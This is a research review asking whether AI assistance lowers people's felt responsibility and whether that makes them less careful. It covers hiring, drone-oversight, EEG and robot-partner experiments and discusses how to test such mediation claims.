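# Does feeling less responsible make people who use AI more careless or more harmful?

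## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Some researchers in psychology, medicine and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) suspect that when people feel less responsible for a decision because an AI helped make it, that feeling itself makes them less watchful, less likely to check and readier to do harm. For example, a recruiter might invite the top five applicants on a list that software ranked from their CVs. She could have opened the files behind the ranking, and the applicant ranked eighth may have been better than the one ranked third. If someone later asks her whose decision it was, she may well answer that it was partly the machine's. On the researchers' account, feeling this way made her less careful. A rival explanation is that she approved the list because she trusted it, wanted to save time, or had a screen on which approving was easier than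 checking. Her feeling less responsible would then be a by-product.

There is little doubt that people follow such lists. In the experiment behind *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 participants screened applicants, and a simulated AI gave some of them racially biased recommendations. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose alone, but followed severely biased picks around 90% of the time. They could have done so because they felt the choice was not really theirs or because they thought the AI knew better, and the 90% figure fits both explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure how responsible participants felt, and then find a way to show that this feeling led them to follow the AI.

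### Responsibility, agency and accountability

Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as theirs to answer for. Researchers usually measure it with a rating. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people who reported illegal online content with AI help, participants rated on a 7-point scale how far they agreed that they "felt responsible for the outcomes" of their decisions. Separate items measured whether they felt in control and whether they felt they were just following the AI's suggestions. It makes sense to separate these because the recruiter can feel in full control of the button she presses and still not regard the ranking as hers to answer for.

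Control is part of a related idea, the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) defines this as the feeling of being at the origin of one's actions and of controlling them and their consequences. Responsibility is about answering for an outcome, and people can be answerable for outcomes they didn't cause, as when a manager answers for a subordinate's mistake. The measures overlap, however. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes that, to get an explicit rating of agency, researchers sometimes ask people whether they were responsible for an outcome.

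Other researchers infer agency from implicit measures, usually temporal binding, which is the tendency to judge the interval between one's action and its effect as shorter than it was. Researchers dispute whether binding has much to do with responsibility. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014), participants triggered tones by pressing keys or listened passively while a computer triggered them. The study found both temporal binding and sensory attenuation, a second implicit measure based on how people perceive tones they trigger themselves. But a person's score on one did not predict their score on the other, and neither predicted their ratings of agency. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* concludes that the relevance of such measures to responsibility is unclear. A change in binding under automation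 is therefore weak evidence about felt responsibility unless the ratings also change.

People are accountable when they expect an audience to evaluate their conduct and to reward or punish them for it. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a research review, notes that many scholars take this external audience to be what separates accountability from responsibility. The recruiter may treat her signature as a formality even if her employer makes her sign every shortlist. Findings about people who must justify themselves therefore may not apply to people who feel responsible. Accountability also does not reliably improve judgement, since the reviewed research links it to weaker biases in some conditions and stronger ones in others.

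### Two links and three behaviours

The claim is that AI assistance makes people feel less responsible, and that feeling less responsible changes what they do. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) describe a version in which people who share a decision with an AI system feel less responsible for it, which leads them to put in less mental effort and therefore accept the recommendation more readily. Pagliari and colleagues similarly call agency a "potential mediator" of the poor performance of people who supervise automated systems. A mediator is something through which one thing affects another. They connect the loss of agency with weaker monitoring, less involvement in the task and a form of moral disengagement.

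Either statement can be true without the other. AI assistance might lower people's sense of responsibility without changing their conduct, or responsibility might strongly affect conduct while assistance leaves it unchanged. Felt responsibility and performance can even move in opposite directions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI system, participants without a choice felt less responsible, but the paper also cites earlier work in which restricting an overseer's choices made the results safer and more accurate, so a lower responsibility rating is not by itself a sign of worse performance.

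"What people do" also needs splitting up, because the literature covers at least three behaviours. Outcome monitoring is how strongly a person attends to and processes the results of an action, including errors. Researchers often infer it from brain activity just after the action. Verification effort is how much a person does to check a machine's output, such as the minutes they spend, the pages they open and the sources they consult. Harmful choice is choosing to do something that cheats or hurts somebody.

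Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others, because they happen at different times and depend on different things. The recruiter checks before she approves, which takes time. She monitors afterwards, when the new hires turn out well or badly, and much of that takes no effort. If she approves a list that she knows screens out everyone over fifty, she has noticed the problem and approved the list anyway. The discomfort or damage to self-image that a person expects from acting wrongly might have stopped her. So a weaker brain response to an error does not establish that she would open fewer files, and opening fewer files does not establish that she would discriminate. The rival explanations also differ. Saving effort is an obvious reason to open fewer files, but it cannot explain an unfair choice that takes as long as a fair one.

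### Comparing ratings with behaviour

The easiest test is to ask people how responsible they felt and see whether those with higher ratings checked more. In an older flight-simulator experiment, airline pilots with a stronger sense of accountability checked the automation more. But checking may make people feel responsible, because someone who has just spent ten minutes going through the files has good reason to feel that the decision is hers. A third factor may also cause both.

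Kupfer and colleagues' data illustrate how a correlation can mislead, though they concern checking and quality of choice rather than responsibility. Participants who spent more time on the detailed applicant pages and opened more of them chose more suitable applicants (correlations between 0.28 and 0.49). But when the experimenters warned a randomly chosen group about system errors, that group checked more on some measures and chose no better. The task was easy, with every group averaging more than four correct choices out of five, so there was little room to improve. Even so, part of the correlation may only mean that careful people both check and choose well.

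### Randomising assistance

A stronger design is to assign the AI at random. If a random half of the recruiters receive the ranking, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference in average responsibility or checking beyond chance is an effect of the ranking. This shows whether assistance lowers responsibility and whether it lowers checking, but not whether one change caused the other.

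Many researchers stop at this point and treat a change in the supposed mediator as evidence for the mechanism. In *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) found that roughly 40% of the political science papers they reviewed that tested a causal mechanism quantitatively did this. They also proved that randomly assigning the treatment is not enough to conclude from a change in the mediator that the mechanism operates, or from no change that it doesn't. If the ranking lowers average responsibility, the recruiters whose ratings fell may be exactly those who check the same number of files however they feel. If the average stays the same, the ranking may have made half the recruiters feel less responsible and the other half feel more responsible because they are now the only humans in the process. If only the first half change how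 much they check, the ranking still affects checking through responsibility. An unchanged average would rule out the mechanism only if the ranking could not lower some people's responsibility while raising others', and no experiment can guarantee that.

Formal mediation analysis tries to go further by dividing the total effect into parts. Let X be 1 for a recruiter with the ranking and 0 for one without, let M(X) be how responsible she feels in that condition, and let Y(X, M) be how many checks she makes. The definitions are then:

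- total effect: the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- effect through responsibility: the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))
- effect by all other routes: the average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The last two add up to the first. The awkward term is Y(1, M(0)), the number of checks a recruiter would make if she had the ranking but felt as responsible as she would have felt without it. Blackwell and colleagues point out that nobody can observe this quantity, even in principle, because one person cannot be in both conditions at once. Researchers have to estimate it from other people, which requires assumptions.

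Suppose, as an invented example, that recruiters without AI rate their responsibility at 6 out of 7 on average and open and read 12 applicants' files. Recruiters with the AI ranking average 5 out of 7 and read 7 files. The assistance has lowered responsibility by 1 point and checking by 5 files. If each 1-point drop in responsibility makes recruiters read 2 fewer files, lower responsibility accounts for 2 of the 5 unread files. Trust, saved effort or the layout of the screen must account for the other 3. The claim would be true, and lower responsibility would explain 40% of the fall in checking.

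Everything hangs on the figure of 2 checks per point. The experimenter assigned the ranking by lot, but nobody assigned recruiters to a level of responsibility. Each arrived at her own level, partly in response to the ranking and partly because of who she is. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* makes the general point that a randomised treatment does not secure the estimate of what the mediator does to the outcome. Here is how the figure could arise with no causal effect of responsibility at all. Half of the invented recruiters in each group are conscientious and half are less so:

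| Invented recruiters | Felt responsibility | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious, no AI | 7 | 14 |
| Less conscientious, no AI | 5 | 10 |
| Conscientious, with AI | 6 | 9 |
| Less conscientious, with AI | 4 | 5 |

The group averages are the same as before. Within each group, recruiters who rate their own responsibility 2 points higher make 4 more checks, or 2 checks per point. The standard regression of checks on responsibility and assistance gives checks = 2 × responsibility − 3 × assistance, which fits every row of the table exactly. An analyst would attribute 2 of the 5 lost checks to feeling less responsible.

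Now suppose the table came about differently. Conscientious people feel more responsible and also check more, but feeling responsible does not make them check more. A pep talk that raised a less conscientious recruiter's responsibility rating from 5 to 7 would leave her at 10 checks. The ranking removes 5 checks from everybody because it saves work, and it separately lowers everybody's rating by a point. The drop in responsibility causes none of the fall in checks, but the regression cannot show this.

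The lottery does not prevent this, even though it gives both groups the same share of conscientious people. The statistics blog Data Colada explains why with an example about weekly mathematics quizzes. If two students study for the same number of hours but only one has quizzes, the student without quizzes probably likes mathematics more. Holding study hours constant therefore means comparing different sorts of people. In the same way, a recruiter who still feels highly responsible with a ranking in front of her is probably more conscientious than one who feels equally responsible without it. Data Colada also simulates data in which the mediator carries none of the effect but the regression attributes all of the effect to it.

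Researchers can partly address this problem by measuring conscientiousness and adjusting for it. Kupfer and colleagues measured it as a possible confounder, using a very short personality questionnaire. But adjustment removes only the influence of what the questionnaire captures, not of other factors such as fear of blame or interest in the task. Confounding can also hide a real effect. For example, experienced recruiters may feel more responsible yet need fewer checks to spot a bad ranking.

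The timing of the questions also makes the claim harder to test. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, randomly gave 300 adults one of three stories about a legal decision, in which an AI did a little, some or most of the work. Ratings of the human reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 out of 7 in the story with the least AI to 3.87 in the story with the most. Liu and Li also calculated indirect effects through the reviewer's apparent control and ownership of the decision, but did not treat them as evidence of a mechanism. Participants had given all the ratings in one session after reading the story, and the items about control partly repeated what the story had told them. They were also judging a fictional reviewer, not themselves, so even the fall in responsibility is only indirect evidence of how users of AI feel. Asking about responsibility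 before the behaviour would put the measurements in the right order, but it would also remind people that they are responsible.

### Randomising responsibility itself

Randomly assigning who feels more responsible would solve the conscientiousness problem. In the invented example, if an experimenter raised responsibility by one point in a random half of the recruiters, their checking would not change, which would show that the 2 was spurious. According to *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), psychologists increasingly and rightly recommend such experiments, though some threats to the inference remain.

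One problem in testing the claim is that experimenters can't directly increase how responsible people feel. They have to use words, which have other effects too. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to shortlist applicants from a dashboard with simulated AI ratings. They told one group that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. These instructions combined a statement of responsibility with an order to check and a demand for justification, so if checking had gone up, no one could have known which part caused the increase.

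The group did not check significantly more than the control group, although its responsibility rating was higher (3.50 against 2.64 out of 5). This is evidence against the link from responsibility to checking, but not strong evidence. The rating came from a single item, which asked participants whether they agreed that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible under the law, so it mixes the feeling with the checking it was supposed to explain. The estimate is also imprecise. For detailed pages opened in the first task, the confidence interval runs from about 4 fewer to about 8 more than the control group, which averaged about 8, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a large one.

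In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 physicians diagnose written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. They randomly assigned what each physician read about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers. Prompts about responsibility, shown when a physician and the AI disagreed, raised accuracy from 59% to 72%. But Liu and Wu acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The prompts may have changed that feeling, or they may simply have led the physicians to look at the case again.

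The most informative programme would combine two experiments, one that randomises assistance and measures responsibility, and another that randomises both. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) develops a combination of this kind for survey experiments. It still relies on the standard mediation assumptions, but researchers can partly test them by running the experiments together. For the recruiters, the most useful comparison would be among those who all have the AI ranking. If raising their felt responsibility by one point, with trust in the ranking and the instructions about checking held fixed, restored about 2 of the 5 lost checks, the claim would be well supported for verification effort. Testing it for monitoring and for harm would still require separate experiments.

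## Does working with AI lower felt responsibility in the first place?

People feel less responsible when an AI leaves them nothing to decide. When they still have a real choice, there is less evidence and it is mixed, partly because few experiments use the same question to measure how responsible people feel with and without AI.

### When the AI removes the choice

In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas and colleagues had 274 online participants oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten videos of flights. During each flight something went wrong, such as a turn in the weather, and the drone handed over control. The video then stopped, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the participant's group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. The correct action was always selectable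 in the first nine flights, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People who could select only one action rated themselves less responsible than people in each of the other groups. The effect was large. The reported test statistic implies that a person's group accounts for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings. Ratings did not differ significantly among people who had two, four or six actions. Faas and colleagues planned the sample to detect a medium-sized overall effect, so they could have missed small differences among those three groups.

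The one-action group was also the fastest and, over the first nine flights, the most accurate. Its members had no options to compare and succeeded if they pressed the only active button. The other groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. Lower felt responsibility therefore coincided with better results, and the AI's restriction to one action can explain both.

The low ratings seem to describe these people's situation fairly. They had pressed the only button available and the drone had crashed. They also agreed less than the others that they had caused the crash or could have prevented, foreseen or understood it. Nobody could have saved the last drone, but people who had passed over other actions had some reason to think that one of those would have worked. The groups' first nine flights also differed. People with one selectable action could crash only by failing to select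 it, while the others made ordinary mistakes. Someone who has already crashed several drones may take the last crash more personally, and the ratings don't show how much of the difference came from this and how much came from having no choice.

If people had passed their responsibility to the AI, they should have rated it as more responsible. The paper is unclear about whether they did. Its abstract reports that judgements about the AI did not change between groups, but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. By the same calculation as before, the group people were in accounts for only about 4% of the variation in those ratings. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ significantly. So people's ratings of their own responsibility fell much more than their ratings of the AI or its developer changed.

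All four groups had the AI, so the experiment can compare tighter and looser restrictions but can't show how working with AI differs from working without it. The six-action group was closest to working unaided, because the system ruled out none of their options. A recruiter who gets a ranked shortlist but can still invite anyone is in a similar position to the groups with several actions, which all felt about equally responsible.

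Research on older automation has found effects in both directions, though it mostly concerns the sense of agency. A review by Pagliari and colleagues describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants had to avoid another aircraft. The more of the work the autopilot did, the less they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. But the review also describes experiments in which assistance made people feel more in control. In one, participants moved an on-screen dot that responded to their commands after a delay, and a computer ignored the wrong commands. They reported a stronger sense of agency than when the computer carried out every command, even though they had less control. In a similar experiment, the increase persisted even when researchers told participants that the machine had improved their performance.

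People seem ready to take credit for good results. Faas and colleagues asked only about a crash, so their experiment doesn't show whether people with one button would also have denied responsibility for nine successful flights.

### When the machine could have acted instead

People may also feel less responsible simply because an AI could have acted too, even if it took away none of their options. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Le, Burke and Bayliss, in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (2026), tested for something close to it in two online experiments, with 123 and 102 participants after exclusions.

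Participants watched a circle grow on the screen and pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the maximum if it turned red. Each participant worked alone in some blocks of trials. In others, a smiling emoji called Bobby, which the instructions introduced as an artificial partner, could also stop the circle. The researchers programmed Bobby to act on 30% of trials, and only once the circle was near its full size. The second experiment added blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act.

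When someone stopped the circle, a tone sounded, and the circle changed colour up to 1.25 seconds later. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought the interval between the tone and the colour change had lasted, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The measure of temporal binding is the reproduced interval divided by the real one, and a lower ratio means stronger binding.

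| Condition | Control, first experiment | Interval ratio, first experiment | Control, second experiment | Interval ratio, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 0.98 | 72 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | – | – | 70 | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63 | 0.91 | 62 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, control ratings fell by about 5 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Le and colleagues analysed only the trials on which participants stopped the circle themselves, so participants had done the same thing on those trials with or without Bobby. Participants stopped fewer circles when Bobby could act (68% against 82% in the first experiment), but this is weak evidence of slacking because Bobby stopped some circles first.

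Temporal binding shifted in the opposite direction, growing stronger when Bobby could act, which is usually taken to mean a stronger sense of agency. This is the less certain of the two shifts. The first experiment's data were only 2.3 times as likely if binding differed between the conditions as if it did not, and combining both experiments raised that ratio to 3.

When Bobby only watched, neither measure differed significantly from when participants worked alone. Control ratings were also clearly higher when Bobby watched than when Bobby could act, so Bobby's presence alone did not lower them. The evidence is weaker for binding, because the ratios did not differ significantly between those two conditions either.

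People's sense of control may depend on what kind of thing they take the machine to be. In an earlier experiment that Le and colleagues built on, working with a robot lowered people's sense of control, but working with a mechanical pump did not. Yet in Le and colleagues' own first experiment, participants who were more inclined to see human qualities in machines gave much the same control ratings as everyone else.

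### When ratings and binding disagree

Le and colleagues argue that the two measures disagree because they reflect different processes. A rating reflects a conscious judgement about who was in control, which is harder to make when a partner might step in. They think binding reflects a more basic link between an action and its effect. A participant working alone had to press the key to avoid the worst outcome. With Bobby there, she could leave it to him, so pressing became more of a choice, and earlier research links choice to stronger binding. This explanation is plausible, but they made no prediction about binding beforehand, so it still needs to be tested. They also acknowledge evidence that binding occurs without intentional action, so it may track cause and effect more than agency.

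Measuring only binding would have led to the conclusion that an artificial partner strengthens the sense of agency, and using only the ratings would have led to the opposite conclusion. Many studies of people and machines use just one of these measures, so their conclusions might also depend on which one they used.

Research on the number of available actions shows how relying on one measure could mislead. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which the sense of agency was strongest with the most alternatives, weaker with a medium number and weakest with one. Le and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that choice strengthens binding, so the gradual pattern comes from an implicit measure. The drone overseers' responsibility ratings dropped only between two actions and one. They therefore don't support expecting a recruiter to feel a little less responsible each time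 her software removes an applicant from the screen, though someone who used binding as a stand-in for responsibility would expect this.

Ratings measure felt responsibility more directly, but they have weaknesses too. Le and colleagues asked participants about control, but interpreted the ratings as a sign of how people attribute responsibility. Every participant also worked both alone and with Bobby, and saw a message after each trial identifying who had acted. Some may have lowered their ratings because they inferred from this set-up that they should.

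### A missing comparison

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* came close to testing this directly. Its 450 participants reported posts that were illegal under German law in a simulated social media feed. A third worked unaided, a third had an AI assistant that recommended one legal provision, and a third had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI favoured the wrong provision, 46% of people given a single recommendation chose the right one, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides.

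The study doesn't show whether the people who followed a bad recommendation also felt less responsible. The questionnaire item asked how responsible they felt "when using AI assistance", which makes no sense for the unaided comparison group, and the paper reports no responsibility ratings for any group.

### Evidence that AI raises responsibility

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) argues that working with AI makes people accept more responsibility. Across four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. The stories gave no reason to blame one member more than the other. Participants then divided responsibility between the two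 on sliders from 0 to 100.

In three experiments, some participants imagined being on the team themselves. They took a larger share of responsibility when their partner was an AI (48 against 41, 59 against 48, and 56 against 45). Participants who judged somebody else also gave the human a larger share when the partner was an AI, by 9 points or more. The research therefore covers both the responsibility observers assign and the responsibility people say they would feel, but no participant had actually processed a loan or made a mistake.

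The fourth experiment compared the two perspectives. When the partner was an AI, participants gave themselves 56 points but gave "Jo", a stranger in the same position, 64. Observers' judgements, such as those Liu and Li collected, are therefore a poor substitute for asking the user.

These findings are consistent with the claim that AI lowers responsibility, because Nyilasy and colleagues never included someone working alone. A loan officer who had processed the applications by herself would presumably take all or nearly all of the blame. In that case, if she would take 56 points with an AI partner and 45 with a human colleague, both partners have reduced her share, the AI by less. The slider also requires participants to give the human any point they do not give the AI, so if they think blaming software is pointless, the human's share rises even if she feels no more responsible. The drone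 experiment avoided this problem by using separate scales for the overseer, the system and the developer.

The proposed explanation is that people see an AI as less free to choose than a human colleague, so the human working with it seems to be the one who could have acted differently. In the second experiment, participants also divided autonomy between the team members, and a mediation analysis attributed about 5 of the 12 extra points of responsibility to the human's greater perceived autonomy. The experiment did not randomise perceived autonomy, so this estimate is only weak evidence that it caused the difference. The explanation does fit the drone results. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse when procedures constrain the human, and an overseer with only one working button has very little freedom to choose.

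### Conditions for the first link

The experiments suggest that felt responsibility depends on whether people think they could have acted differently. People feel much less responsible when they can only approve or refuse an AI's choice, at least after a bad outcome. They rate their control modestly lower when an artificial partner could have acted, and military cadets rated their responsibility lower when an AI advised them. But in one study, people who shared an inspection job with a machine did not feel less responsible. There is also no good evidence that ordinary advice, which users can accept or ignore, has much effect. People may even feel more responsible when AI replaces a human colleague.

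Felt responsibility fell most clearly where people had least to decide, which is a problem for the wider claim. If an overseer has only one button, feeling less responsible can make her act worse only by making her less likely to refuse a bad action. Faas and colleagues did not test for this, since the single action was correct in nine flights and refusing it could not save the drone in the tenth. According to their results section, the one-action group rejected what it was offered 22 times in about 700 decisions, compared with between 6 and 11 times in each of the other groups. Those counts are small, and the discussion section gives a slightly lower total, but they don't suggest that people who felt less responsible had stopped questioning the machine.

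## Do people monitor errors and outcomes less when they feel less in control?

In several experiments, people had weaker brain responses to the result of an action when a partner had shared the decision or could have acted instead. They also tended to feel less in control or less responsible. This fits the idea that feeling less responsible makes people less watchful, but the researchers did not show that the feeling weakened the brain response, or that people with weaker responses went on to miss or repeat more errors. Most of the partners were other people or a toy robot, not AI systems.

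### What the brain signals measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. Other brain activity hides the response to any single event, so researchers align recordings from many trials to the moment the event happened and average them.

Studies of outcome monitoring mostly look for one of two dips in the averaged voltage. The error-related negativity follows a mistake that a person notices for themselves, and the feedback-related negativity comes about a quarter of a second after news of a result appears. *The Social Situation Affects How We Process Feedback About Our Actions* (2019) describes an experiment on pairs of people that produced both. Participants showed an error-related negativity after pressing the wrong key, which they noticed at once, and a feedback-related negativity after learning of their partner's mistakes, which they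 could see only from the screen. The recruiter should show the first signal if she clicks on the wrong applicant and realises it immediately, and the second if she reads that someone she hired has turned out badly.

The feedback signal is larger when a result is worse than expected, and researchers link it to learning and motivation. It also seems to depend on whose result it is. In experiments with piano duets, the signal was strongest for a player's own mistakes, weaker for joint mistakes and weakest for the partner's mistakes.

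A smaller feedback signal therefore suggests that the brain reacted less to bad news in the first fraction of a second, but it doesn't show why. The person may have felt that the result was not really theirs, expected it, cared little about it or been thinking about something else. The signal also doesn't measure what they do next. The recruiter might react weakly to the news and then spend an hour working out what went wrong.

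### A balloon that somebody else could stop

*Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2016) examines two possible reasons why people feel less agency in groups. They may play down their own part after seeing a bad result, or the presence of someone else who could act may change how they experience their action and process its result. In the paper's EEG experiment, participants had the same control over the results of their actions whether they acted alone or beside another player. They reported a lower sense of agency beside the other player, and their feedback-related negativity, a brain response to outcomes, was smaller.

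The same group examined the effect with a brain scanner in *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018). Participants arrived in pairs and were told they would play a game together, one inside the scanner and one outside. Each actually played separately, and a computer program controlled the other player's moves.

On each trial, a balloon grew towards a pin at an unpredictable speed, and participants could press a button to stop it. If they stopped it, they lost between 1 and 30 points, generally fewer the larger the balloon had grown. If it burst, they lost between 80 and 99. On half the trials, the co-player could also stop the balloon, and if the co-player did so, the participant lost nothing. Participants therefore did best on these trials if the co-player acted, like a bystander who hopes another passer-by will help. After seeing how many points they had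 lost, participants rated how much control they had felt over the outcome, from 1 to 8.

Beyer and colleagues analysed only the trials on which the participant stopped the balloon. The participant's action was therefore the same in both conditions, and a red frame on the screen confirmed who had acted. Even so, the 20 people whose scans were analysed rated their control 0.54 points lower when the co-player could also have stopped the balloon (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95). Among another 19 people who played outside the scanner, ratings fell by an average of 0.26 points, which was not significantly different from the fall inside it.

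People have more reason to disown a loss of 30 points than a loss of 2. If participants reported less control with a co-player because they were shifting blame, the gap between their control ratings when playing alone and with the co-player should have widened as losses grew. Participants did report less control after larger losses, but the gap did not change significantly with the size of the loss. They reported less control with the co-player even when things had gone well and they had little to disown.

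This is evidence against simple blame-shifting, although the test was mild. A thousand points were worth £1, so the worst result in the analysed trials cost participants 3 pence. The analysis left out trials in which the balloon burst, the one really bad outcome. With 20 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest widening of the gap.

### Less responsibility, or less attention?

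Beyer and colleagues attribute their results to what happens before the action. A person playing alone only has to watch the balloon. With a co-player, she also has to guess whether the other person will step in, which makes it harder to decide when to press. Because the decision feels less smooth, she feels less in control and monitors the result less.

There is independent evidence that difficult choices reduce the feeling of control. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants pressed one of two keys depending on the letter in the middle of a row. When the surrounding letters called for the same key as the middle letter, participants responded faster and felt more control over the coloured shape that followed than when the surrounding letters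 called for the other key. Participants did the task alone, so they had no one to share responsibility with.

The scans partly support this explanation. While participants waited to act beside a co-player, they showed more activity in several regions that are often active when people think about others' intentions. In one of these regions, the precuneus, activity was higher on trials where participants rated their control lower, but this link was weak and not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing four regions (p = 0.068). A mediation analysis also gave no evidence that precuneus activity explained the co-player's effect on the ratings.

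The evidence for weaker monitoring was mixed too. When the result appeared, visual areas were more active in people who had played alone, which Beyer and colleagues interpret as closer attention to the outcome. They had also predicted that prefrontal areas would respond less to outcomes when a co-player was present, but they did not find this. The scanner detects slow changes in blood flow, so it could not measure the feedback-related negativity itself.

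If their explanation is right, the co-player distracts the participant, and the distraction lowers both her sense of control and her attention to the result. That would weaken the claim that feeling less responsible makes people careless. Beyer and colleagues compare the co-player's effect on agency to that of doing a second task at the same time. Removing the distraction would restore the participant's attention, but reassuring her that she was in control would not.

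Participants rated their control after seeing the result, so the data don't show whether feeling less in control made people pay less attention to the result or paying less attention made them feel less in control.

### Shared decisions and orders

*Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* measured feelings of responsibility more directly. El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022) had 40 people choose between pairs of gambles while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity. Participants chose alone, with one other person, or in a group of five that decided by majority vote. In a fourth condition, someone else chose for them and they pressed a preset button. On some trials, they rated how responsible they felt for the outcome.

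Participants felt less responsible when they played in a team. The brain's response to outcomes, about 200 milliseconds after they appeared, also weakened as responsibility decreased across conditions. The brain activity that prepares a hand movement was also weaker when participants decided with others. This could not have been a reaction to a bad result, because it occurred before they saw the outcome.

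However, sharing a decision in this experiment reduced people's actual control. A participant in a group of five could be outvoted, and in the fourth condition she had no choice at all. Her response to the outcome may have been weaker because she knew this, and not because of a separate feeling of responsibility. The balloon experiments come closer to isolating the feeling, because they compared trials in which participants had done the same thing.

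El Zein and colleagues also found that people claimed extra responsibility for good outcomes when they played with others. So people adjust their ratings in their own favour in some settings, although this doesn't seem to explain the balloon players' lower ratings.

People also feel less agency when they inflict pain on someone under orders than when they choose to do it, as Silver, Tatler and colleagues note in *Social Agency as a continuum* (2020). In a 2016 experiment by Caspar, Christensen, Cleeremans and Haggard, temporal binding was weaker when participants acted under orders than when they chose freely. According to El Zein and colleagues, the tone marking the outcome also produced a smaller N1, an early brain response to a sound, under orders. A later experiment, *Only giving orders?* (2018), again found weaker binding under orders, this time given by another participant instead of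 the experimenter.

The N1 reflects how strongly the brain processes a sound, whether or not the sound signals an error. A smaller N1 is therefore evidence that people process outcomes less strongly in general, not that they fail to notice errors. Orders also differ from most AI advice, which people can ignore, as the recruiter can ignore her software's ranking. The closest equivalent to following orders in the experiments with machines is the drone overseer with one working button.

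### When the other player is a robot

Researchers at the Italian Institute of Technology replaced the human co-player with Cozmo, a small wheeled toy robot that stopped the balloon by tapping a cube. They programmed it to tap the cube in 60% of the shared trials, once the balloon reached 90% of its full size, unless the participant had already acted. Like the artificial partner Bobby, Cozmo gave no advice but could act in the participant's place.

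In *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction* (2018), Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues tested 18 people. When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at 6.21 out of 8 with the robot Cozmo awake and 6.47 when they played alone. This difference is small, about half the size of the one in the scanner experiment with a supposed human partner. However, the two estimates are too imprecise to show that robots have less effect than people. As with the human partner, the difference did not depend significantly on how many points participants had lost.

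Hinz, Ciardo and Wykowska (2020), in *ERP markers of action planning and outcome monitoring in human–robot interaction*, then analysed EEG recordings from 27 people who played with the robot Cozmo. Large losses produced a smaller feedback-related negativity when participants played with Cozmo than when they played alone. An earlier brain response, in visual areas, was also smaller with Cozmo when participants had reason to expect the worst outcome, which suggests they paid less attention to bad results.

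This is the closest parallel to the original EEG finding, and it shows that a machine can produce the pattern. But in the two robot experiments, control ratings fell by about the same amount whatever the loss, while the weaker brain response appeared for large losses. If feeling less in control weakened the response, one would expect the two to follow a more similar pattern. The experiments also used different participants, so they don't show whether those who felt least in control had the weakest responses.

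Czeszumski, Gert and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring*, had people keep a ball moving around a circular track with either a human or a robot partner. Occasionally the ball veered outwards, and the partners had to bring it back. Brain responses over the front and centre of the scalp were stronger when the partner was a robot. This does not directly contradict the Cozmo result, because the experiment compared working with a robot to working with a human, not to working alone. It does mean that people don't always monitor less when they work with a machine.

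### From a robot to an AI assistant

Beyer and colleagues' explanation of their findings suggests that the effect may not carry over to the recruiter. Balloon players had to guess whether and when someone else would act. Ciardo and colleagues think participants treated Cozmo in much the same way, as something with intentions of its own. The recruiter may trust her software's ranking too much, but she doesn't have to keep guessing what the software will do next, because it has already produced the ranking and will not send an invitation before she does. An AI agent that can send invitations by itself would be more like Cozmo.

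The partner's goals may also matter. Silver and colleagues argue that people feel more agency when they cooperate and less when they don't. They note that some experiments on joint action do not show the loss of agency that Beyer and colleagues' account seems to predict. Players in the balloon game shared a danger, but each protected their own points and gained if the other gave up points to stop the balloon. An assistant that helps the recruiter find good applicants is closer to a cooperative partner. But Silver and colleagues reviewed research on human partners, and the review by Sahaï and colleagues suggests that people find it harder to feel joint agency with machines, especially machines that don't seem human.

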